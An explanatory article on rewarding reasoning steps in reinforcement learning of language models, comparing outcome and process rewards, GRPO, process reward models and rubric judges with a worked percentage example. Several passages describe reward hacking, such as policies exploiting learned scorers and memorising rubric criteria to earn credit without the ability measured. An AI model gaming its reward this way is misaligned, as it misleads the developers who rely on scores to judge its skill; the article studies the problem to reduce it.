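# Rewarding good reasoning steps in failed attempts without teaching models the rubric

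## What does a reasoning model get rewarded for?

Language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and the same reward applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt.

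The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A trace is the full text of one attempt, which many papers call a rollout or trajectory. A step is a part of a trace that makes one move, such as an inference, a calculation or a tool call. A verifier is anything that checks a trace or a step, such as a short program, a formal proof checker or another language model. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward also depends on the steps.

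An outcome verifier can be very simple. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model puts its answer in a box, a line of code extracts the number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77, "regardless of how the model arrived at it".

### Four attempts at one sum

Suppose the policy makes four attempts to find 15% of 240, add 14, and halve the result. The correct steps give 36, then 50, then 25.

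| Trace | 15% of 240 | Add 14 | Halve | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| B | 34 (wrong) | "34 + 14 = 50" (wrong) | 25 | 1 |
| C | 36 | 50 | 20 (wrong) | 0 |
| D | 24 (wrong) | 38 | 19 | 0 |

Trace B starts two too low, but a later addition error adds two back, so its final answer is right. This is an unsound success, meaning a right answer reached through at least one wrong or unjustified step. Trace C is correct until the last line. Its first two steps are its good prefix, meaning the steps of a failed trace that come before the first error. Trace D takes 10% where it should take 15%, and its later arithmetic is correct but starts from the wrong number.

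Training now has to turn four rewards into changes to the policy. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network of roughly the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each trace with the other attempts at the same question. If a group of G traces has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of trace i is

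$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage is the number that sets how strongly training makes a piece of text more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). In the example the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so A and B get +1 while C and D get −1. (Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, which shrinks these to ±0.87 and changes nothing else.)

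Under an outcome reward, GRPO then gives every token in a trace that trace's advantage. For each token, the training program divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the trace, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It updates the policy to increase the total, which raises the probability of tokens in traces A and B and lowers it in C and D. The program limits how far the policy moves in two ways, neither of which distinguishes good steps from bad ones. It clips the ratio, so that moving a token's probability far beyond its old value doesn't increase the total further, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

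So training encourages the incorrect "34 + 14 = 50" exactly as much as A's correct addition, and it discourages C's correct 36 and 50 exactly as much as C's halving mistake. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, which means deciding how much each step contributed to the result. Here is the example broken down by answer and step:

| | Step is sound | Step is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Encouraged, as it should be (A's 36, 50, 25) | Encouraged, wrongly (B's 34 and its false addition) |
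| **Answer wrong** | Discouraged, wrongly (C's 36 and 50) | Discouraged, as it should be (C's 20, D's 24) |

The aim is to fix the two wrong cells without spoiling the other two.

Outcome rewards work better in practice than the table suggests. A policy sees thousands of questions, and a correct percentage calculation appears more often in successful traces than in failed ones, so its average advantage over many groups should be positive. In mathematics, at least, wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. Averaging helps less with errors that reliably end in the right answer, such as a lucky guess on a question with few possible answers. It also requires groups with mixed results. If all four traces had failed, every reward would equal the mean, and the policy would have learned nothing from C's good prefix. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains a general reasoner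 by starting from mathematics, filters out any group whose attempts are all right or all wrong.

### From scoring steps to checking answers

The obvious remedy is to score the steps, which researchers tried well before GRPO existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison on a natural-language task, using grade-school word problems. One model learned by imitating step-by-step solutions written by people. Another generated its own solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer, a procedure that would keep all of trace B and discard all of trace C. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the imitator and 23.5% for the answer-trained model. But among solutions with right answers, annotators found at least one bad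 step in 11.4% of the imitator's and 19.8% of the answer-trained model's. The annotators disagreed a good deal, and counting only errors that both raters marked lowers the figures to 4.8% and 7.9%, with the imitator still making fewer errors.

One of the answer-trained model's real solutions resembles trace B. The problem was to find how many face masks a man needs for two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice per outing. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12.

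In the same experiments, Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts a score, using only labels for whether the final answer was right. Surprisingly, its predictions at each step agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than computing the answer internally. Reinforcement learning with this reward model, instead of a direct check of the answer, cut the share of right answers with bad working from 12.4% to 5.5%. Answer labels can therefore provide some information about steps if they are used to train a reward model. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

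OpenAI then collected step labels on a much larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition-style problems, marking each step positive, negative or neutral and stopping at the first mistake. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, or PRM, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so one step that looks wrong gives the whole solution a low score. When the PRM picked the best of many sampled solutions, its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 samples per question, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers alone and 61.3% for a majority vote.

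Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to credit assignment. Step labels show where a long solution went wrong, which a model has to infer if it learns only that the solution failed. They also reconcile their finding with the near-tie of 2022. A few step labels do about as well as many answer labels, and step labels do better once there are many of them.

The experiment showed that a PRM is good at choosing among finished solutions, but the team never trained the solution-writing model against the PRM. The result therefore doesn't establish that a policy will reason better when a PRM supplies its reward. Unlike a fixed set of solutions, a policy in training can adapt to its scorer. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped for a method both "more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision, but acknowledged that it was unknown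 how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, also included a version for step scores. A PRM scores every step of every trace, the program subtracts the mean of all those scores and divides by their standard deviation, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose a perfect scorer gave 1 to each step before the first error and 0 from there on. Then C's three steps would get about +1.5, +0.3 and −0.8, whereas the outcome reward gave −1 to all of them. B's would get −2.5, −1.7 and −0.8. Both wrong cells of the table would change sign, though this depends on the scorer being perfect. B's correct halving of 50 would still get a negative advantage, because every step after the first mistake scores 0.

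Over the following year, the field mostly moved toward rewarding final answers rather than individual steps. Lambert and his collaborators coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training against an answer check in their work on the Tülu 3 models in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. For R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled 16 traces per question and rewarded a correct final answer, plus correct formatting, with no constraint on the reasoning in between. It left out learned reward models for these tasks, including PRMs, because policies had learned to exploit them. Accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This result made the case for labelling steps by hand look weak to many people.

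In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, raised the objection again in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If three of a hundred attempts at a problem reach the right answer, he said, "every single token gets upweighted" in those three, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute of work yields one number, which training spreads over the whole trace. Under GRPO's formula, each success in this example has an advantage of about +5.7 and each failure about −0.18, so on hard problems a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning can have a very strong effect on training. Karpathy still thinks the earlier imitation methods were much worse. Asked why process rewards had not taken over, he replied that it is trivial to automate answer matching but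 not partial credit.

### Practice in late 2026

Reinforcement learning has since grown from a small part of training into the larger part. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many computing hours as its initial training from text. For Beam, released in October 2026, the figure is more than 170%. Large runs now cover around a million environments, each a task setting with its own way of scoring. Rewards now reinforce any unintended behavior over a far longer stretch of training than they did in early 2025.

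For mathematics and code, the reward is still typically a deterministic check and the algorithm is typically GRPO, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026). Many other tasks have no answer key, and the usual substitute is a judge with a rubric. A judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a response meets written criteria. A rubric is the list of criteria, each with a weight, and is often specific to one prompt. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge on its own usually applies implicit criteria, and a rubric makes them explicit. In a typical recent set-up, from *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the policy writes eight responses to each prompt and GPT-5.4 Mini judges each response on every criterion. The weighted results are combined into one reward per response, and these rewards are compared within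 the group, as they are for mathematics and code.

Giving one reward per response leaves the credit problem unsolved. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that a rubric whose single criterion is correctness is the same as the ordinary answer check. With a longer rubric, the reward reflects more criteria, which could include the quality of the working, but by default every token still receives the same advantage. Rubric rewards also depend strongly on the quality of the verifier, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar criticism of PRMs, arguing that a learned step scorer brings back the gameability that answer checking had removed.

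The second difficulty, which would remain even if credit reached each step separately, is that a policy can learn any written standard for good steps by rote. A rubric for the running example might ask a response to state the percentage, show the addition and show the halving. Trace B meets all three criteria. If the first criterion were tightened to "obtains 36", a policy trained on this prompt often enough could learn to open with 36 without calculating anything, which fails when the question says 260. This can happen even if the rubric never appears in the prompt, because training makes text that earns credit more likely, whatever the reason it earned it. Reward hacking is raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Rubric memorisation is reward hacking in which a policy earns credit through what it has picked up about the criteria or the judge, and lacks the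 ability the criteria stand for.

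## How often does an answer-only reward misjudge the steps?

The running example contains both kinds of mistake by design, but real traces also contain many. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to problems from DAPO, a widely used set of mathematics training questions. The solutions came from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. The team split each solution into steps and had a language model judge every step.

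| | Traces | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, some step wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, all steps correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, some step wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

In the right-answer traces, 350 of 1,928 steps were wrong (18.2%). In the wrong-answer traces, 1,622 of 3,252 steps were correct (49.9%). An answer-only reward would therefore wrongly reward or penalize 38% of these steps. Half of the right-answer traces had at least one wrong step, like trace B.

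These figures depend on how the judge counted. The judge received the correct final answer and an instruction to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows properly from an earlier mistake passes. Under this rule, four of the six steps in traces C and D are correct, but only the two in C belong to a good prefix.

The judge also makes mistakes. If every step of a finished solution is correct, its answer should be correct too, so the 18 traces in the third row either contain an error the judge missed or stopped before the end. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the same kind of check passed every step in 4 of the untrained model's 26 failed solutions. Xie and colleagues compared a different judge, the one that applies rubrics during training, with human annotators, but that comparison doesn't cover these step verdicts. The 18.2% and 49.9% are therefore best read as rough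 estimates.

### How much of a failed attempt is worth keeping?

Counting only the steps before the first error gives a lower figure. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 random failed traces from the early training of Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model in the same family. They scored each step with a PRM and treated the first step scoring below 0.8 as the first error. By this measure, 88% of the traces began with at least one correct step, and the steps before the first error made up 34% of the trace on average.

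These verdicts also come from a model. On a sample of 300 traces, the PRM picked the same first error as OpenAI's o1 in 60.3%, an earlier one in 25.0%, and a later one in 9.3%. The pattern was similar on ProcessBench, a benchmark with the first error marked in each solution. Because the PRM more often stops too early than too late, Liu and colleagues think the true length of the good prefixes is probably more than 34%.

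A good prefix is useful only if the policy can finish the problem from there. To test this, Liu and colleagues had a partly trained Qwen3-4B-Base attempt each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times. They cut every failed attempt just before its first error and sampled 32 continuations from each remaining prefix. On 8 problems, all the original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. On one problem, at least one original attempt succeeded but all the continuations failed. They conclude that failure on hard problems often happens because a sound attempt goes wrong partway through, not because the model lacks knowledge.

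The test supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it allowed many more continuations than ordinary attempts. A problem with 32 failures can supply up to 32 prefixes, and so up to 1,024 continuations. If the policy solves a problem in 0.5% of ordinary attempts, the first 32 would all fail about 85% of the time, while 1,024 fresh attempts would almost certainly include a success. The result shows that some of these prefixes weren't dead ends, but showing that continuing from them works better than starting again would require a comparison with 1,024 fresh attempts.

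### Do the mistakes average out?

Misjudging 38% of steps might still do little harm if, as suggested earlier, the mistakes average out over many traces.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this argument into a theorem about whole traces. For a given question, let p be the share of traces with sound reasoning. Let α be the probability that a sound trace reaches the right answer, and β the probability that an unsound one does. In a large group, the mean reward approaches μ = pα + (1 − p)β. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages under GRPO approach

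$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does (α > β), the first number is positive and the second is negative. GRPO then makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The theorem also requires each group to contain both correct and incorrect answers (σ > 0).

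Across the 997 traces in Xie and colleagues' table, sound traces reached the right answer 92% of the time and unsound ones 25%. If we treat all the traces as one large group, the formulas give average advantages of about +1.08 for a sound trace and −0.29 for an unsound one. The theorem doesn't cover single steps, but a similar calculation works for them. About 49% of correct steps were in right-answer traces, compared with 18% of wrong steps, which gives average advantages of roughly +0.21 and −0.44. So the average advantages have the right sign, but the advantage is much smaller for a correct step than for a fully sound trace.

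Even these numbers probably favour the averaging argument too much. Easy questions produce both more correct steps and more right answers, so pooling different questions widens the gap. Training compares each trace only with other attempts at the same question, so this part of the gap disappears.

Wen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained models by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on answers alone. An 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning several times. When only answers counted, the untrained model caught up with or overtook the trained one once both had enough attempts at each problem. But on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 if a success also required sound reasoning. Many of the untrained model's right answers had apparently come from bad reasoning.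 The benefit of training was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and absent on a third that includes many physics problems.

Their training run shows the limits of averaging. The share of right answers backed by sound reasoning rose from the start, but slowly. After 180 training steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The formulas suggest this is hard to fix because, once almost every trace gets the right answer, α and β are both close to 1 and the reward can no longer separate sound traces from unsound ones.

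Averaging can also fail earlier than this. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong habit may happen to produce right answers, in which case α > β no longer holds and training can reinforce the habit. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that, in general, outcome labels alone provide evidence about a step only through its effect on the distribution of outcomes. Trace B's two errors cancel out, so together they don't affect the outcome.

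### Shared openings

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to a method that scores steps, under mild assumptions about how the software computes the update. When several traces for the same question begin with the same words, the equivalent method rewards that shared opening with the average outcome of those traces. The proof relies on identical openings receiving identical updates, so only the sum of their advantages matters. Such overlaps were very common when Sullivan and Koller trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with groups of 6 and 36 traces.

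Suppose A and C use the same words up to the 50. A succeeds and C fails, so their shared opening has an average reward of 0.5. This equals the group's mean, so the opening gets a net advantage of zero. The penalty from C's failure and the reinforcement from A's success cancel out, leaving the good steps they share with no net reinforcement.

Liu and colleagues see this cancellation as a conflict that wastes the information in a good start. It can also be seen as a reasonable estimate of how often the policy succeeds from that point, compared with its average on the question. But a sound opening can have a low success rate simply because the policy keeps making mistakes later. Sullivan and Koller give an example in which most of a successful trace gets a negative advantage because other traces with the same opening failed, so the update makes the successful trace less likely. Models trained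 with their proposed correction for this imbalance did better on reasoning benchmarks and reached their peak performance sooner. The equivalence also helps only when openings match token for token, so two traces that do the same calculation in different words share no credit.

### Is outcome supervision harder in principle?

A theoretical result seems to support outcome rewards more strongly. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show that learning from total rewards need not require vastly more data than learning from step rewards. They study offline learning, where the only data is a fixed collection of traces. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in a trace add up to its known total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these estimates.

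Suppose there are n traces of H steps each. Let J(π) be the true average total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average according to the fitted step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the method can choose from, and the ≲ sign omits a constant. The error shrinks as data accumulate and grows only polynomially with the number of steps, H. This can still require a lot of data, since the amount needed to keep the bound fixed grows with H³.

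The important quantity is coverage, C, which measures how much more often the new policy takes any given action in any given situation than the policy that produced the data. Suppose there are ten successive choices between two options, where neither option affects which choices come later. The data contain each option half the time, and the new policy always takes the first. Each action is then twice as common under the new policy, so C is 2, but the full sequence of ten actions is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common. Before this result, it was natural to expect the difficulty of learning from outcome supervision to depend on the full-sequence ratio.

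A fitted reward could overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, leaving the total correct. But if many traces reach the same situation from different beginnings and continue to different endings, these errors can't cancel in all of them.

For language models, this advantage mostly disappears. When the policy writes one token at a time, its situation is the entire text so far, so traces that have diverged are never in the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage of single actions here essentially reduces to the coverage of whole traces. Two traces that both arrive at 50 would count as being in the same situation only if it were described more coarsely, for example by the current number instead of the full text.

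The theorem also guarantees only a policy with a high total reward, not sound reasoning. Trace B already has the highest possible total despite its two errors, and step rewards fitted to add up to that total need not mark either one.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does find an advantage for step labels, under different assumptions. If the steps aren't redundant, a verifier learning from chains of n steps needs more examples with outcome labels than with step labels, by a factor that grows like n/ln n. For 20 steps this factor is about 6.7, the same ratio that the paper's experiment measured. The result is compatible with Jia and colleagues' equivalence, which ignores polynomial factors, because n/ln n is smaller than n. But needing almost seven times as much data matters a great deal if the labels are expensive.

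### Hard questions

Neither averaging nor the equivalence result helps much when right answers are very rare. If the policy solves a question in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 92% chance of containing only failures, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the data don't cover the successful policy, so C has no useful upper bound.

Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this problem to support their method of training on good prefixes. They model reasoning as a tree of steps with H levels, where few paths lead to the right answer. With an outcome reward, the number of samples standard training needs grows at least as fast as 2^H/H. With a reward for good prefixes, it grows no faster than H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 levels, these expressions come to about 52,000 and 20. The gap is large because a model trained on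 outcomes learns nothing until it happens to reach a complete solution, while the prefix reward lets it learn one level at a time. The practical gain should be much smaller, because a real policy doesn't start from blind guessing and a real scorer sometimes misidentifies the first error.

### Comparisons in training

Answer labels accept unsound solutions that reach the right answer, and they don't show where errors occur. Lightman and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate these two faults. They trained three series of reward models on the same solutions. The first learned from answer checks. The second learned from a large PRM's label for each whole solution, which can reject an unsound solution with a right answer but doesn't show where the error is. The third learned from the same PRM's labels for each step. The second series was noticeably better than the first, and the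 third beat both at every amount of data. Both faults therefore seem to matter, at least for training a model to choose among finished solutions.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared several mixtures of process and outcome reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, changing only the reward. The process reward was the share of a trace's steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces that ran much too long. They tested answers on 1,319 questions and examined the reasoning on 45 of them.

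| Process weight | Outcome weight | Right answers | Traces with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% | Not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% | Not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% | 40% |

Process reward alone beat outcome reward alone by almost ten points. Adding a small amount of process reward to outcome reward did worse than adding none, which Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. Each mixture has only one accuracy figure, so it is hard to tell whether that dip would recur in another training run.

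According to the abstract, process-only training produced more valid steps than outcome-only training, but the last column shows that it produced the fewest valid traces on the 45 questions. Its solutions were long, and GPT-4o, which judged the errors, often found contradictions in them. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that the higher accuracy came from better reasoning.

The comparison is also not a full test of step-by-step credit. The process reward uses a full reference solution, so it contains much more information than the answer alone. It also combines the step scores into one number per trace, so sound and unsound steps in the same trace still get the same advantage. If the check compared only calculation results, traces B and C would each match two of the three reference numbers and get the same reward.

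Model size is a further limit. A very small model often fails, so outcome rewards are scarce and the hints in a reference solution are especially valuable. A stronger model finds more right answers by itself and may have good methods that the reference doesn't contain.

Studies of larger models find that too much process reward can hurt performance. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to reason and use tools, a process weight of 0.3 gave the best results, with 63.3% on AIME 2025. Raising the weight to 0.7 cut this to 33.4%, and lowering it to 0.1 gave 51.7%. *OASES* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for information, and its best process weight was 0.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model but 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. At both sizes, some process reward was better than none. The three studies define process reward differently, so their weights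 aren't directly comparable. Still, the studies give little reason to expect the process-only reward that worked best for a 0.5-billion-parameter model to also work best for a much larger one.

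## What makes a reasoning step good, and who can tell?

A process reward needs a definition of a good step, and researchers use at least three. A step is *correct* if it follows from the question and the steps before it. Its *value* is the chance that the policy will reach the right answer by continuing from there. Its *progress* is the change it makes to that chance. If V_k is the chance after step k, then

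$$\text{progress}_k = V_k - V_{k-1}$$

These definitions can give different results for the same step. In the made-up figures below, the first three rows are different ways to continue a solution that the policy would finish correctly 60% of the time. The last row comes from trace B, where correct arithmetic after the 34 leads to 24, so the trace is almost certain to fail until the false addition brings it to the right answer.

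| Next step | Correct? | Chance before | Chance after (value) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip that the policy often notices later | No | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| A true restatement of the question | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A sound start on a route too hard for the policy | Yes | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Trace B's "34 + 14 = 50" | No | 0.02 | 0.95 | +0.93 |

Value and progress both rank trace B's false addition above everything else in the table, because they depend on where a step leads and not on whether it is true. The false addition's value is ten times that of the sound start. Correctness has a different weakness, which is that a restatement counts as correct no matter how often the policy repeats it.

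Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that process rewards should measure progress. They want the policy to reach more right answers, and they point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover one. Trace B's false addition is useful for that purpose, but anyone trying to mark down unsound successes would need to catch it.

### Labels from people

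People can judge a step's correctness directly, though the best-known human labels also partly reflect progress towards the solution. Lightman and colleagues' instructions for these labels, called PRM800K, defined a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also had to move towards the solution, and all remaining steps were negative. The distinction between positive and neutral hardly affected the trained PRM, whose accuracy at choosing among finished solutions fell by only 0.8 points when neutral steps were counted as bad instead of good.

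Labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. Before the main phase, each had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers later mixed more test questions into the ordinary work and used them to identify labellers whose quality had slipped.

The team mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, since the PRM must have missed an error in each. In a smaller simulation, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling. It also skewed the data toward wrong answers. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, so PRM800K can't contain many solutions that, like trace B, reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

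### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with an automatic test. It cuts a trace after a step, has a model write several continuations, and counts how many reach the known answer. The share that succeed is an estimate of the step's value. *Math-Shepherd* converted this to a yes-or-no label, counting a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. Training Mistral-7B with rewards from a PRM trained on these labels raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

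The labels can still be badly wrong about single steps. The sound start in the table leaves the policy a 5% chance of success, so all 8 continuations will fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the procedure will then label this correct step bad. It will almost always label the slip good, because the slip leaves a 50% chance of success and at least one of 8 continuations will succeed 99.6% of the time.

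Using the share of successes instead of a yes-or-no label helps only a little. With 8 continuations before the slip and 8 after it, the estimated chance of success would rise instead of fall about a quarter of the time. For a drop of 0.10 to equal two standard errors, nearly 200 continuations would be needed at each point.

More sampling also can't fix the mismatch, because a perfect estimate for the sound start would still be 0.05. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. Mistakes in the continuations lower the earlier step's score, so the score depends on which model writes the continuations. A stronger model might finish the hard route easily, and the same step would then get a high score.

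### Progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues treat this dependence as a design choice. They first explain why they prefer progress to value, using the example of beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. A search that ranks by value can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one.

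They then measure progress under a separate policy, which they call the prover. For a step a taken after the prefix s, the combined reward is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here Q^π is the chance that π, the policy in training, succeeds after the step. A^μ is the step's progress under the prover μ, and α is the weight on that progress. The prover has to differ from π because a standard policy update already compares each step with what π would otherwise achieve from the same prefix, so adding π's own progress would only make the same update larger.

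A very strong prover doesn't help distinguish good steps from bad ones either. It can finish from almost any prefix, so both kinds of step show progress near zero. A very weak prover has the same problem because it fails from almost any prefix. According to Setlur and colleagues' analysis, a useful prover's progress values vary a lot between the steps the policy takes, and the prover doesn't rank those steps in the opposite order to the policy.

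An easy way to get such a prover is to give the original policy K attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 4, chances of 0.01 and 0.05 become about 0.04 and 0.19, which are much easier to tell apart, but chances of 0.50 and 0.60 become 0.94 and 0.97, which are harder to tell apart. So the right K depends on how often the policy already succeeds. Setlur and colleagues used this method in beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

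Sampling continuations for every step during reinforcement learning would be slow, so the team trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress. Policies trained with this verifier were over 7 points more accurate than policies trained with a reward model that scored only final answers, and they reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had gained only 1 or 2 points. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy, so the benefit can't come just from copying a stronger model.

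Under this reward, the good prefix of trace C can earn credit even though the trace fails, but the false addition in trace B can earn more.

### The probability of the known answer

A cheaper method skips the continuations and looks at how likely the policy thinks the correct answer is. After each step, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, append the known answer y* to the trace and read off the probability that the policy assigns to it. A step's score is the change in that probability:

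$$\Delta C_k = \pi(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \pi(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k-1})$$

where x is the question and z_{≤k} stands for the first k steps. This is a form of progress too, but under a prover that has to stop reasoning and answer at once. It needs no continuations and no second model.

Wang and colleagues add 1.2 times this score to the trace's outcome advantage, which here is its reward minus the group's mean. Suppose the probability of "25" starts at 0.05 and is 0.30, 0.80 and 0.10 after trace C's three steps. With an outcome advantage of −0.5, the steps get advantages of −0.20, +0.10 and −1.34. The halving mistake gets by far the largest penalty, and the correct addition gets a small positive advantage. In trace B, suppose the probabilities after the three steps are 0.02, 0.80 and 0.97. With an outcome advantage of +0.5, the steps get +0.46, +1.44 and +0.70, so training encourages the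 false addition most strongly.

Training with the method raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 41.0% to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also made the traces 11% to 14% shorter. The step scores could not replace the outcome reward. On MATH, training with both reached 72.0%, compared with 68.8% for the outcome reward alone and 50.1% for the step scores alone.

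Wang and colleagues also compared their scores with the human labels in PRM800K, leaving out neutral steps. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.75 and 0.80 for five models. This is weak evidence that the scores can identify bad steps, because about 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. If a sample has the same mix and the task is to pick out correct steps, labelling every step correct would give a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.84.

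Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a similar signal to shorten traces. They work with ℓ_k, the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after step k, and reward a step only if it beats the best value so far:

$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

A policy that goes wrong and then returns to where it was gets no reward for the return. When the reward uses log probabilities, raising the probability of a one-token answer from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so early steps towards an unlikely answer can still earn a large reward.

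By this measure, most steps have very small gains, and only 4% have a gain above 0.5. When a correct trace is longer than the typical correct trace for its question, Li and colleagues put most of the length penalty on the steps with the smallest gains. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model produced 56% less text, and its average accuracy rose from about 42% to 46.5%. They apply the step scores only to traces with correct answers because they consider the scores too noisy on wrong ones, so Trace C's good prefix would get no credit.

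### After an error

Trace D shows why step labels become unclear once a trace has gone wrong. Its addition, 24 + 14 = 38, is correct given the wrong 24 before it, so the judge that Xie and colleagues used would pass it. Lightman and colleagues' labellers would have stopped before reaching it. The step's value and progress are both close to zero because the trace was already very unlikely to reach the correct answer before this step.

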